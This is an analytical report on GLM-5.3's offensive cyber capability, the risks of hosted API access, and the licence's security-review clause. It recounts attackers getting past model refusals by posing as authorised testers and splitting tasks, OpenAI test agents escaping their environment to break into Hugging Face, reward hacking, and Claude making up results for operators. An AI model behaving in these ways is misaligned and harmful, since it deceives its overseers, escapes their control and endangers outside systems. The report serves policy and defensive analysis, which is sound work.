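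OpenAI's procedure may also have helped GPT-5.6 Sol a little. OpenAI stopped the runs after two or six real hours on the fast API and acknowledges that some exceed those limits after the conversion, so a few of Sol's successes might have come too late under Z.ai's rules. Excluding them is unlikely to close the gap, since Sol's two-hour count of 216 is far above GLM-5.3's six-hour count of 130.

### What outside testers found

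The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 24.4% in Z.ai's table. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier.

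Scores from different testers aren't directly comparable. CAISI gave Mythos Preview 57.2%, but Penligent reports that OpenAI's table gives it 74.2% on the same benchmark. The small gap between CAISI's figure and Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't show that Z.ai has nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. CAISI used its own version of the software and counted the flags across all its runs, whereas Z.ai credited a model with any flag it captured in at least one of three runs.

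In July, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2% on ExploitBench against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was wider at the last stage, where Kimi K3 ran its own code on none of the 41 tasks and the best closed models did so on 20. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the 20 as an average across several models and reports that Kimi K3 completed an attack on AISI's simulated company network at least once. An agent therefore doesn't need to master V8 to get through a weakly defended network.

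Z.ai reports an average ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 but not the number of tasks on which the model ran its own code. With that score, it probably did so on some tasks, because few models capture every flag at the lower stages, but the average alone doesn't confirm this.

Tests on real products are harder still. FrontierCyber, a test suite from the security firm Irregular, uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* explains that the agent gets no hint about where to look. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both showed relevant research skills on FrontierCyber, but neither produced a confirmed attack.

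Even a high ExploitBench score doesn't guarantee a complete attack on a browser. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could identify flaws and parts of exploits in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, but it did not produce a full exploit chain by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports the same limit for hardened targets in general. These results date from mid-2026, and OpenAI's later models have solved AISI's harder network without a planted route.

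KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an outside test of difficult software projects. This makes Z.ai's claims about better coding more credible. Coding skill helps with exploits, but FrontierSWE doesn't measure exploitation.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It based this on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using short tests of single skills and its simulated networks. Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 465* that the gap had narrowed during the year. GLM-5.3 roughly fits AISI's estimate. It scored 12.1% on ExploitGym in two hours, slightly below the 13.4% that GPT-5.5 scored in the benchmark's paper. The GPT-5.5 version in that test dates from 23 April, just under four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The task sets and time limits differ somewhat, so this is only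 a rough check.

The lag of a few months is in what the models can do, and most users of a closed model can't use all of its abilities. In nearly all of these comparisons, the testers had permission to use the closed models with their outer safeguards off. Wang, Schiller and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters stopped 88% of the attempts before the agent used any tools, and none of the other attempts came close to an exploit. The researchers used ordinary prompts, so a determined attacker might do better.

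CAISI found that GLM-5.2, by contrast, refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. Z.ai has added safeguards to GLM-5.3, according to eWeek, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. For someone without special approval from OpenAI or Anthropic, an open-weight model months behind theirs may therefore be better for building exploits.

### The disclosure ledger

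Benchmarks reuse old flaws, whereas Z.ai's Security Disclosure Ledger is a public register of new ones. It contains the 2,436 findings in 269 projects that the company announced at the launch. According to noze, Z.ai rated 1,097 of them (45%) as critical or high severity. Axios uses the same two categories.

Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 findings, more than half of the total. A laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325, one at Nankai University 212, and the security company NSFOCUS 205. Z.ai credits its GLM models with the discoveries, but the total also depends on how many projects these teams scanned, what other tools they used and how carefully they checked the results. It includes findings from more than one GLM model, so it can't be used as a score for GLM-5.3.

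Checking matters because raw results can far outnumber real discoveries. While testing agents on CyberGym, Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 759 crashes in versions of programs that already had the relevant fix. Only 35 of these still occurred in the latest version, and human review narrowed them to nine previously unknown flaws, noze reports. All but 53 of Z.ai's findings were still under embargo on 18 August, so outsiders couldn't tell how many would survive a similar review.

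The ledger contains little evidence about chaining. It lists flaws individually and doesn't record whether anyone built exploits for them or combined them. Projects average about nine findings each, but a project's findings may not form a chain if, for example, they are all ways to crash the same image library. The severity ratings don't show which flaws could be combined.

The more flaws a system has, the more likely it is that some can be chained. Doubling the number of known flaws roughly quadruples the number of pairs that might work together, and an agent can test many of them with little compute. Defenders also have an advantage, because fixing either flaw in a pair breaks the chain, even if nobody had noticed that the two could be combined.

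## What unrestricted API access adds to the risk

GLM-5.3's weights are now public, so anyone with the right machines can run it without a host, though few people own such machines. A host that sells API access to the model gives attackers nothing they couldn't in principle get elsewhere, but it spares its customers the expense, the setup and much of the waiting. How much attackers can benefit from this depends on what the host checks.

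API access is *unrestricted* when the host does not check who its customers are, limit the cyber tasks the model will do for them, or monitor their use, and lets each customer send requests at a very high rate. Without an identity check, a banned customer can return under another name. Without limits on tasks, a customer can use the model to build a working exploit, and without monitoring, the host won't notice. A high rate limit lets an attacker finish before a slow review would have caught them.

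Few commercial services fit the whole definition of unrestricted access, if only because paying customers leave a payment record. Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, hosts GLM-5.3 at Z.ai's list prices, and its API requires an account and a secret key. Anyone can also try the model on a Cloudflare web page without setup or authentication, though a chat page is poorly suited to running an agent that needs hundreds of turns. The API accepts an abuse-monitoring identifier for the customer's own end user. This can help Cloudflare tell apart the users of a company that resells access, but the customer fills in the field, so it doesn't prove who anyone is.

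### What a host supplies

The most obvious thing a host supplies is hardware. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of computation but no memory, because different tokens need different parameters and the machine has to keep all of them ready. Cornelißen reports that the uncompressed files take up 1,508 gigabytes. A host buys that memory once and shares it among all its customers, so someone who needs the model for a weekend pays only for what they use.

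A host can also run many copies of an agent at once. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists a speed of 90 tokens per second, at which an attempt that produces 800,000 tokens takes about two and a half hours. A thousand such attempts would take more than three months one after another, but about a day if a hundred ran at once. Parallel runs help an attacker most when they can't interfere with each other, such as when each has a different target or works on the attacker's own copy of a program, where a failure sets off no alarm. A hundred agents probing one live network at once would be easy to notice.

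Hosts sell the model ready for use in an agent. Cloudflare's version has a context window of about a million tokens and supports function calling, which lets the model call tools through a harness. The customer still needs to supply the harness, but good ones are free.

Hosting also makes bans less effective. A banned user can open another account, either at the same host or at a competitor that accepts the same request format. Criminals trade stolen API keys, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A host that looks up the owner of a stolen key finds a real customer with a clean record.

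A ban is less useful the more an attacker has done before it takes effect. Suppose a host needs 24 hours to notice an attacker and close the account. In that time, an attacker using a hundred simultaneous runs could complete about 970 attempts of the size described above, compared with about 50 under a limit of five simultaneous runs. A rate limit therefore reduces the damage that slow detection allows, although it doesn't identify anybody.

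### The price of a thousand attempts

The following illustration uses Z.ai's list prices and an assumed amount of text for each attempt.

| | Tokens per attempt | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 1 million | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| Cached input | 20 million | $0.26 | $5.20 |
| Output | 0.8 million | $4.40 | $3.52 |
| **One attempt** | | | **$10.12** |
| **1,000 attempts** | | | **$10,120** |

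Most of the tokens are cached input because a model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the earlier text at every turn. The host charges less for text it has already processed. An agent that resends 100,000 tokens of earlier text on each of 200 turns sends 20 million tokens this way. At the full input price, the same attempt would cost about $33.

If attempts are independent, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 1,000 attempts. ExploitGym gives a better idea of what the money might buy. Its two-hour limit allowed GLM-5.3 at most 828,000 output tokens, close to the amount in the table. If each of the 869 tasks cost $10.12, the whole test would cost about $8,800, or $84 for each of the 105 exploits that counted. That is very little for work that can take an expert days. But the benchmark gives the model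 a known flaw and an input that triggers it, so the $84 doesn't include finding the flaw or getting past a real target's defences.

Some hosts charge even less. At Doubleword's half-price batch rate, for jobs that can wait up to 24 hours, the attempt would cost $5.26. Batch processing works well for checking thousands of files independently, but not for an agent that must see each result before its next step, because 200 turns could take 200 days.

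Cornelißen's example of self-hosting is a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, which costs a little over €10,000 and has just enough memory to load a 467-gigabyte compressed copy. The machine costs about as much as the thousand hosted attempts but is far slower. No published speed is available for it, so the table below assumes 20 tokens per second. The table also assumes that a rented server costs $40 an hour and can handle ten runs at once, each at 90 tokens per second. The times cover only generating the output.

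| Route | Cost of 1,000 attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's API, 100 runs at once | $10,120 | 1 day |
| Z.ai's API, one run at a time | $10,120 | 103 days |
| Rented server, 10 runs at once | $9,900 | 10 days |
| Own computer, one run at a time | €10,000 and electricity | 463 days |

On these assumptions, a group with enough work to keep a rented server busy pays no more than it would for the API, and no host sees its prompts. But a server costs the same when it is idle, so someone who needs only twenty attempts would pay much less using the API. The purchased computer becomes cheap only after a long time, but its owner can keep using it for the price of the electricity.

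Cornelißen argues that publishing the weights helps attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for API access. At the prices above, $20 buys two attempts, so the argument is stronger for beginners than for anyone planning a large campaign. The argument also implies that hosts matter most for attackers who have little money or need the model only occasionally. Restrictions on hosts would hinder a state intelligence service less, because it can buy its own machines.

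### Attacks through a host's API

The most detailed account of an attack through a host is the host's own report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

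The group got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences, and by dividing the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. As the host, Anthropic could see the pattern across these tasks, including thousands of requests at a peak of several per second, far faster than a person can work. Anthropic detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. The group had already broken into several targets by the time Anthropic stopped the attack.

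Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic alone, which named no victims, published no technical traces that outsiders could check, and used the case to recommend Claude for defence. But some of the findings reflect badly on Claude, which often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Models have improved since then. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out several months after this campaign, so any host of GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 now offers a stronger model than GTG-1002 probably had.

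Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, documented a Chinese-speaking attacker who tried several AI model hosts in 2026. The attacker ran an agent mainly on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's own API. The attacker had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming tools through a relay service, and GLM-5 and other Chinese models through Alibaba's cloud, but left little trace of using them. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI's systems had also disabled an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the attacker.

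DeepSeek could also have seen the prompts, but Unit 42 mentions no intervention by DeepSeek. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker probably chose the most permissive model available. The agent's own attempts failed because the targets' settings happened to block the exploits, but the attacker, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. OpenAI's controls seem to have worked on its own service, but they didn't end the campaign because the attacker could use another provider's model.

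### The attack on Taiwan's government

The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 is harder to assess. Dream, the Israeli security company that uncovered it, found an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), up to eight agents worked in parallel in each of 12 waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, broke into 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They then scanned government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and energy companies.

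Dream called the attack "near-autonomous" and said such a system needs careful adjustment by people, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*. Taiwan's digital ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, as Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*. SecureWorld went further than this evidence when it called the attack "fully autonomous" in its headline. The ministry's statement confirms that attackers used agents against government bodies, but Dream declined to share its data with the two reporters, so its detailed figures lack independent confirmation.

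It is also unclear whether a host could have seen the attack. CyberScoop describes the attackers as using open-source models, but the two components it names, Hermes and OpenClaw, are harnesses, which can connect to a model anywhere. The attacker in Unit 42's investigation also used Hermes and connected it to DeepSeek's API. The attackers in Taiwan may have run their model on their own machines. If they rented it instead, a host received four days of prompts and could have intervened. The model refused some steps until they described the work as authorised testing, much as GTG-1002 had done. The refusals don't settle whether the model was hosted, because a downloaded model also keeps its refusal training unless someone removes it.

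In a similar, later case in Thailand, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found a server with an AI agent's logs and evidence that attackers had entered several systems at the finance ministry, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. As in Dream's and Unit 42's cases, researchers learned the details from the attackers' own files, which in Unit 42's case the agent had accidentally put online. More careful attackers leave less behind, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total. A host with good logs can look for misuse in them without waiting for attackers to expose their own files.

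### Exposed models that anyone can use

The closest thing to fully unrestricted access is a downloaded model that someone runs on their own machine and leaves open to the internet, perhaps often by mistake. *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines exposed this way in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them were persistently online and produced most of the activity. Nearly half of all the machines had tool use switched on, which let the model run code or connect to other systems.

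A stranger who finds one of these machines can use it for free and without an account. The model's developer can't see the requests. The machine's owner could look at them or close the connection, but may not know that anyone else is using the machine.

The study is better evidence of opportunities for misuse than of actual attacks. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, but the instructions of the other three quarters are unknown. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed a model's safeguards. Many of the models were versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which come in sizes that run on ordinary computers. GLM-5.3 needs so much memory that far fewer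 people are likely to leave a copy open by accident, so commercial hosts probably matter more for this model.

### Harm without a malicious customer

A host can know all its customers and still cause serious harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

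The attack happened because the barrier between the agents and the outside world failed. Checking users could not have prevented it. OpenAI was the developer, host and customer, so it knew who was running the agents and why, and it had set up the test for a legitimate purpose. Even so, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended.

Training can make such behaviour more likely. A model trained to maximise a score may find ways to raise it without doing the task properly, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Z.ai studied this problem while training GLM-5.3 and tried to prevent it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also restricted the internet addresses that the agent could reach in its exploitation tests, which its model card says was to prevent cheating. A customer who tells an agent to make a test pass may not think to set such a restriction.

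A more capable model can also do more damage when it strays from its task, even if it strays no more often than a weaker one. This should be rare in normal use, because most tasks have nothing to do with hacking and hosts can screen requests with classifiers. But a large host runs many agents. If a host served a million runs a day and one in 100,000 ended in an attack on an outsider, there would be ten attacks a day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and GLM-5.3 could behave better or worse.

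A host therefore has to limit what agents can reach as well as who uses them. If it runs the tools on its own computers, it can block all outside connections except those the task needs. If the customer supplies the harness, the host can refuse or stop suspicious requests, but only the customer can restrict network access. The outside systems that agents might reach need protection too. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for information technology and media, cites the Hugging Face incident in an advisory that tells organisations to revoke and replace access tokens after every use, which prevents agents from getting in with old stolen tokens.

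### How much does an open model add?

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about how much danger a new open-weight model adds. Some of the harm would have happened anyway, with other models or without any, so the *marginal risk* of a release or a hosted service is only the harm it adds beyond what attackers could already cause.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks unrestricted access adds a lot to the risk. On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, he warned that attacks would probably speed up considerably once open-weight models came close to the best closed ones in cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to Z.ai's launch page.

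In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" from open models but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News. Their main security argument was that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength to detect, simulate and respond to the attacks. They also argued that open models allow more people to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

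Each of these companies has money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, which compete with cheap open ones. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, and Google and Microsoft rent them computers. These interests are a reason to look at the evidence behind the companies' arguments, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong.

Brockman predicted that attacks would accelerate, and the letter opposed a ban on open weights. Someone could agree with both and also want hosts to check who uses the strongest models.

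GLM-5.3 adds little to what was already available for finding flaws. In the table on Z.ai's model card, it is only 1.2 points ahead of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro-0813, on CyberGym. It adds much more for exploitation, as its lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitBench shows. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code in the joint British and American test. But that result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which came later and is considerably better at exploitation.

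Better exploitation matters more in some attacks than in others. Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that the agents in Taiwan used known weaknesses such as poor passwords and functions left open by mistake. An older model is good enough for that kind of target if the attacker can run it cheaply and in parallel, which a host makes easy. GLM-5.3 is likely to add more against better-protected software, where a weaker model can find the flaw but can't turn it into an exploit.

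Even then, somebody has to use the model effectively. After the release of GLM-5.2, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many AI-generated exploits and malware found in real attacks weren't very good. He thought most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a massive scale. This was a fair reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster, but it may not last, because better models and ready-made harnesses reduce the skill attackers need.

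Defenders gain from the same improvements. Z.ai has started a programme that lets open-source maintainers scan their code for bugs with a GLM model, Axios reports. Cornelißen mentions a maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in his own software. A self-hosted model without such restrictions might have analysed it. Hugging Face had the same trouble with refusals after the break-in. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that the cost of a capable intrusion had collapsed while the cost of defending a company hadn't changed. He gave no figures, and AI should make some defensive work cheaper too. But attackers do have an advantage in timing, because they can use a working exploit immediately, while finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written a fix and users have installed it.

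The weights are already public, so the relevant risk is what a host's service adds beyond the other ways of running the model. Refusing a customer achieves little if ten other hosts accept them. It achieves more if the other hosts also screen customers, because an attacker must then pay for hardware or accept a weaker model. Screening also affects defenders, and a small company or volunteer maintainer is less able than a state-backed group to buy hardware instead.

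## The GLM-5.3 licence clause: whom it binds and what it asks

Z.ai did not announce the security review at the launch of GLM-5.3, so hosts learned of it only when the weights came out. The review applies to the largest hosts, and all others may sell access to the model without telling Z.ai.

### From launch to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It gave a select group of launch partners access first and said it would widen the group later, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Z.ai's API opened on 19 August, according to a headline linked from 每经网's *智谱GLM-5.3上架Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Chinese business news item. At least one other company sold access before the weights were public. Bitdeer AI, a cloud company much smaller than the hyperscalers, advertised GLM-5.3 as live while still saying the weights were expected about two weeks after the launch. Bitdeer must have received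 a private copy or relayed its customers' requests to someone who had one.

noze says the GLM-5.3 weights came out on 25 August, and Cornelißen says 28 August. The later date is more likely, because *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which covers the 26 August release of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, still lists the GLM-5.3 weights as due. Hugging Face records that Z.ai created the model's page there on 25 August, but a developer can create a page privately and publish it later. On either date, Z.ai kept to the two weeks it had announced.

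Z.ai disclosed little about what it did in those two weeks. It evaluated the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Of these, only the training is built into the weights that people can download. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, which it can do only on its own service.

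Z.ai's model card has pages of benchmark scores and notes on how Z.ai obtained them, but no results from the safety evaluation. It doesn't name the partners, describe the attacks they tried, or report how often the model refused harmful requests before and after the extra work. It also doesn't explain what result would have made Z.ai wait longer. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

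The delay was still unusual. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

### What the clause requires

The licence is a short file in English and Chinese. According to noze, it follows the MIT licence almost word for word and adds an explicit right to run, deploy and fine-tune the model. It covers the weights, the configuration files and the code for running and training the model. The one added condition is the security review, which a company must pass if both of these are true:

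- The company or any of its affiliates operates a model-as-a-service business.
- The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months.

According to noze's summary, the licence's definition of model-as-a-service covers any business that lets third parties run or fine-tune a model and gives them a real say in its inputs, parameters or training data. This includes an ordinary API, because the customer writes the prompts. A company that runs a model only for its own employees is not covered, since employees aren't third parties.

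The definition has two exclusions. *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the first covers products for end users in which the model's abilities are "solely embedded" in particular features or harnesses. A photo program with a button that writes captions would qualify. A programming assistant probably would too, because it runs the model in a coding harness, even though its users can type almost anything into it. This exclusion is wide for a security rule, since a good programming assistant already contains much of what an agent needs to find flaws. The second exclusion covers companies that only relay requests to models hosted by others.

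The $10 billion threshold applies to all of the group's revenue, not just its revenue from AI. A group with $9.9 billion in revenue from supermarkets and $200 million from hosting models is therefore over it. The 12 months don't have to match a financial year. If a company's revenue is $9 billion in one calendar year and $12 billion in the next, it crosses the threshold during the second year, before its annual accounts show it. The word "any" could also cover a company that passed $10 billion years ago and has since shrunk, though Z.ai probably didn't mean that.

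A company that meets both conditions must pass the review before it uses GLM-5.3 or its derivative works "for any commercial purpose". Derivative works should include fine-tuned and compressed versions, so a hyperscaler can't avoid the review by hosting someone else's modified copy. The scope and method of the review "shall be reasonably determined by Z.AI", according to the text that Brand and Lambert quote.

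### Seven cases

The table applies the clause to seven typical users. An *endpoint* is an address where a hosted model receives requests and returns answers.

| User | Does the group operate model-as-a-service? | Is group revenue over $10 billion? | Is a review necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler that sells a GLM-5.3 endpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same hyperscaler, using GLM-5.3 only internally | Yes | Yes | Yes, for commercial work |
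| Large retailer with no hosting business | No | Yes | No |
| Small independent host | Yes | No | No |
| Small host partly owned by a giant | Yes | Only if the owner is an affiliate | Depends on "affiliate" |
| Request router | No, if it only relays | Either | No |
| Anyone who uses GLM-5.3-Flash | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No |

Z.ai evidently had in mind hyperscalers that offer GLM-5.3 through an endpoint. But on the quoted text, a cloud company with a model-as-a-service business must also wait for the review before its own programmers can use GLM-5.3 to write code for its products, even if it never offers the model to customers. The clause applies to any company that operates such a business, whichever models the business offers, and the duty covers every commercial purpose. This is more surprising, because no outsider can send the model a prompt when its use is internal, so a review of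 the host has little to check. Brand and Lambert introduce the clause as one for inference and fine-tuning providers, which correctly describes the companies it covers but makes the duty sound narrower than it is.

For the same reason, the exclusion for end-user products helps only groups that have no model-as-a-service business. If the cloud company builds GLM-5.3 into a photo program, that program isn't model-as-a-service. But the company still runs such a business elsewhere, so it needs the review before it can sell the program.

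A large retailer can use GLM-5.3 to answer customers' questions, write its software or plan its deliveries, however high its sales. But it has to be sure that no other company in its group sells access to models. It might well become a model-as-a-service operator itself if it launched a service that let its suppliers send their own prompts to GLM-5.3 through an API, or fine-tune the model on their own product data.

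Small hosts are free to sell the model, and several do. Vultr, a cloud company with revenue far below the threshold, lists GLM-5.3, as do Cloudflare and Doubleword. They can offer it on any terms they choose to anyone, including customers that a hyperscaler has turned away. A small host can probably also rent its machines from a hyperscaler without triggering the review, because the small host copies and runs the model while the hyperscaler only supplies computers.

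Request routers fall under the exclusion for relaying. Vercel's *GLM 5.3 now available on AI Gateway* announces one such service, and the gateway company Opper lists 27 routes to the model through different providers and regions. A router that never copies the weights may not need a licence for them at all. But the exclusion doesn't cover the host that runs the model, and a router that starts running the model on its own machines becomes a host.

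GLM-5.3-Flash falls outside the clause because Z.ai released it under the unmodified MIT licence. A hyperscaler can therefore sell Flash immediately, without the review, and Flash may be nearly as good as GLM-5.3 for ordinary programming. Laurent cites Z.ai's scores of 63.4 for Flash and 66.9 for GLM-5.3 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. The two models may differ more in their ability to exploit software, which DeepSWE doesn't measure. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and GLM-5.3 94,403 times, according to noze.

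### Who counts as an affiliate

How the clause applies to a partly owned host depends on the meaning of "affiliates". Brand and Lambert point out that the English text doesn't define the word, while the Chinese text uses *关联方* (*guanlianfang*), a term that Chinese law defines. They consider this uncertainty a barrier to adoption.

In English-language contracts, an affiliate usually means a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a parent company with it. The Chinese term can cover more companies. For example, China's accounting standard on related parties also counts companies linked by joint control or significant influence, and accountants normally presume significant influence when an investor holds 20% of the votes.

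Suppose a technology group with revenue of $200 billion a year owns 30% of a host with revenue of $50 million, but doesn't control it. Under the usual English meaning, the two are not affiliates, so only the host's revenue counts and the host needs no review. Under the accounting definition, they are related and their combined revenue is far over the threshold, so the host needs a review before it can earn anything from the model. The host would need the review under both definitions if the group owned 60%, and under neither if the group owned 5% and had no other influence.

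The clause applies if the licensee *or any of its affiliates* operates a model-as-a-service business, so an investment in a small host can also bring the investor under it. A retailer that has used GLM-5.3 for a year without needing the review would need it after buying a small company that hosts models. The clause has no grace period for this, or for a host whose revenue grows past the threshold. Read literally, it would require both to stop all commercial use until they had passed the review.

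A host that is unsure how Z.ai interprets the word can ask the company in writing. Even an informal answer would help, because Z.ai would then find it hard to sue the host for relying on it.

### A review without published rules

The clause requires a company to pass the review but gives no standard for passing. Z.ai could look only at how the host protects customer data, or it could examine how the host verifies users and detects attacks. A host that wants to prepare can't tell from the licence which Z.ai will choose.

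The clause also sets no deadline for Z.ai to start a review or give its decision. Delay alone can hurt a host, because a strong model may have only a few months before a better one replaces it. The clause does not specify fees, who sees the host's confidential information, whether a pass expires, or what happens after a failure. A host that disagrees with the result cannot appeal to anyone outside Z.ai.

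The word "reasonably" gives hosts some protection. The summaries by noze and Cornelißen omit it, and noze describes the clause as requiring discretionary authorisation to use the model. If Z.ai demanded access to a host's unrelated business secrets, or invented a new test each time the host passed the last one, the host could argue that Z.ai had broken its own terms. The word applies to the review's scope and method, but it is less clear whether it also limits how long Z.ai may take or how strictly Z.ai may judge the results.

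A host would also have to find a court to hear that argument. The MIT licence names no governing law and no court. If the review clause is the only addition, as noze reports, the GLM-5.3 licence doesn't name any either. A Chinese developer and an American host could then spend months disputing which court should hear the case.

Around the launch, Z.ai published an application form inviting organisations in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to explore collaborating with the company. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is a demonstration copy of that form. Membership of the programme wouldn't by itself satisfy the licence.

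### Which hosts have passed

As of December 2026, no host appears to have announced taking, passing or refusing the review, but some companies that the clause covers offer the model anyway.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the clearest example. It sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service, and its parent company's revenue is many times the threshold. AWS added GLM-5 to Bedrock on 18 March, according to its *Minimax M2.5 and GLM 5 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). It added GLM-5.3 on 6 October, a little over five weeks after the weights came out. *Z.AI*, the Bedrock documentation page on Z.ai's models, describes GLM-5.3 as a flagship model for agentic coding and doesn't mention a review.

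News reports on the arrangement are about money. According to 钛媒体's *GLM-5.3上架Amazon，智谱打开海外收入分成通道*, AWS shares revenue with Z.ai based on customers' use of the model, and several other overseas cloud companies have similar arrangements. Alibaba Cloud has signed one too, and Huawei Cloud, which already lists GLM-5.3, has agreed in principle to something similar. Alibaba and Huawei are also well over $10 billion.

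The public licence contains no duty to share revenue, so AWS and Z.ai must have a separate agreement. This makes it unclear whether the security review took place. AWS may have passed it during the five weeks. Z.ai may instead have written its security requirements into the contract or dropped them, since a developer can license its own model to a particular company on different terms. The presence of GLM-5.3 on Bedrock is therefore good evidence that Z.ai gave permission, but not that anyone carried out a review.

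The absence of other large hosts would be no easier to interpret. A cloud company may leave a model out because it expects little demand, its customers worry about Chinese models, or it offers a competing model. Only a statement from the company or Z.ai could show that the review was the reason.

### What Z.ai can do about a breach

If a hyperscaler skipped the review, Z.ai would probably first send a letter demanding that it stop. If that failed, Z.ai could sue for copyright infringement, breach of contract, or both.

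The copyright claim would be that the licence permits commercial use only after a host passes the security review, so a host that hasn't passed is copying the weights without permission. American courts have accepted this kind of argument for software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the author of freely available code could sue for infringement when someone ignored the conditions in its licence. A successful claim could lead to an injunction ordering the host to take the service down. The claim's weakness is that weights are numbers produced by a training process, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them.

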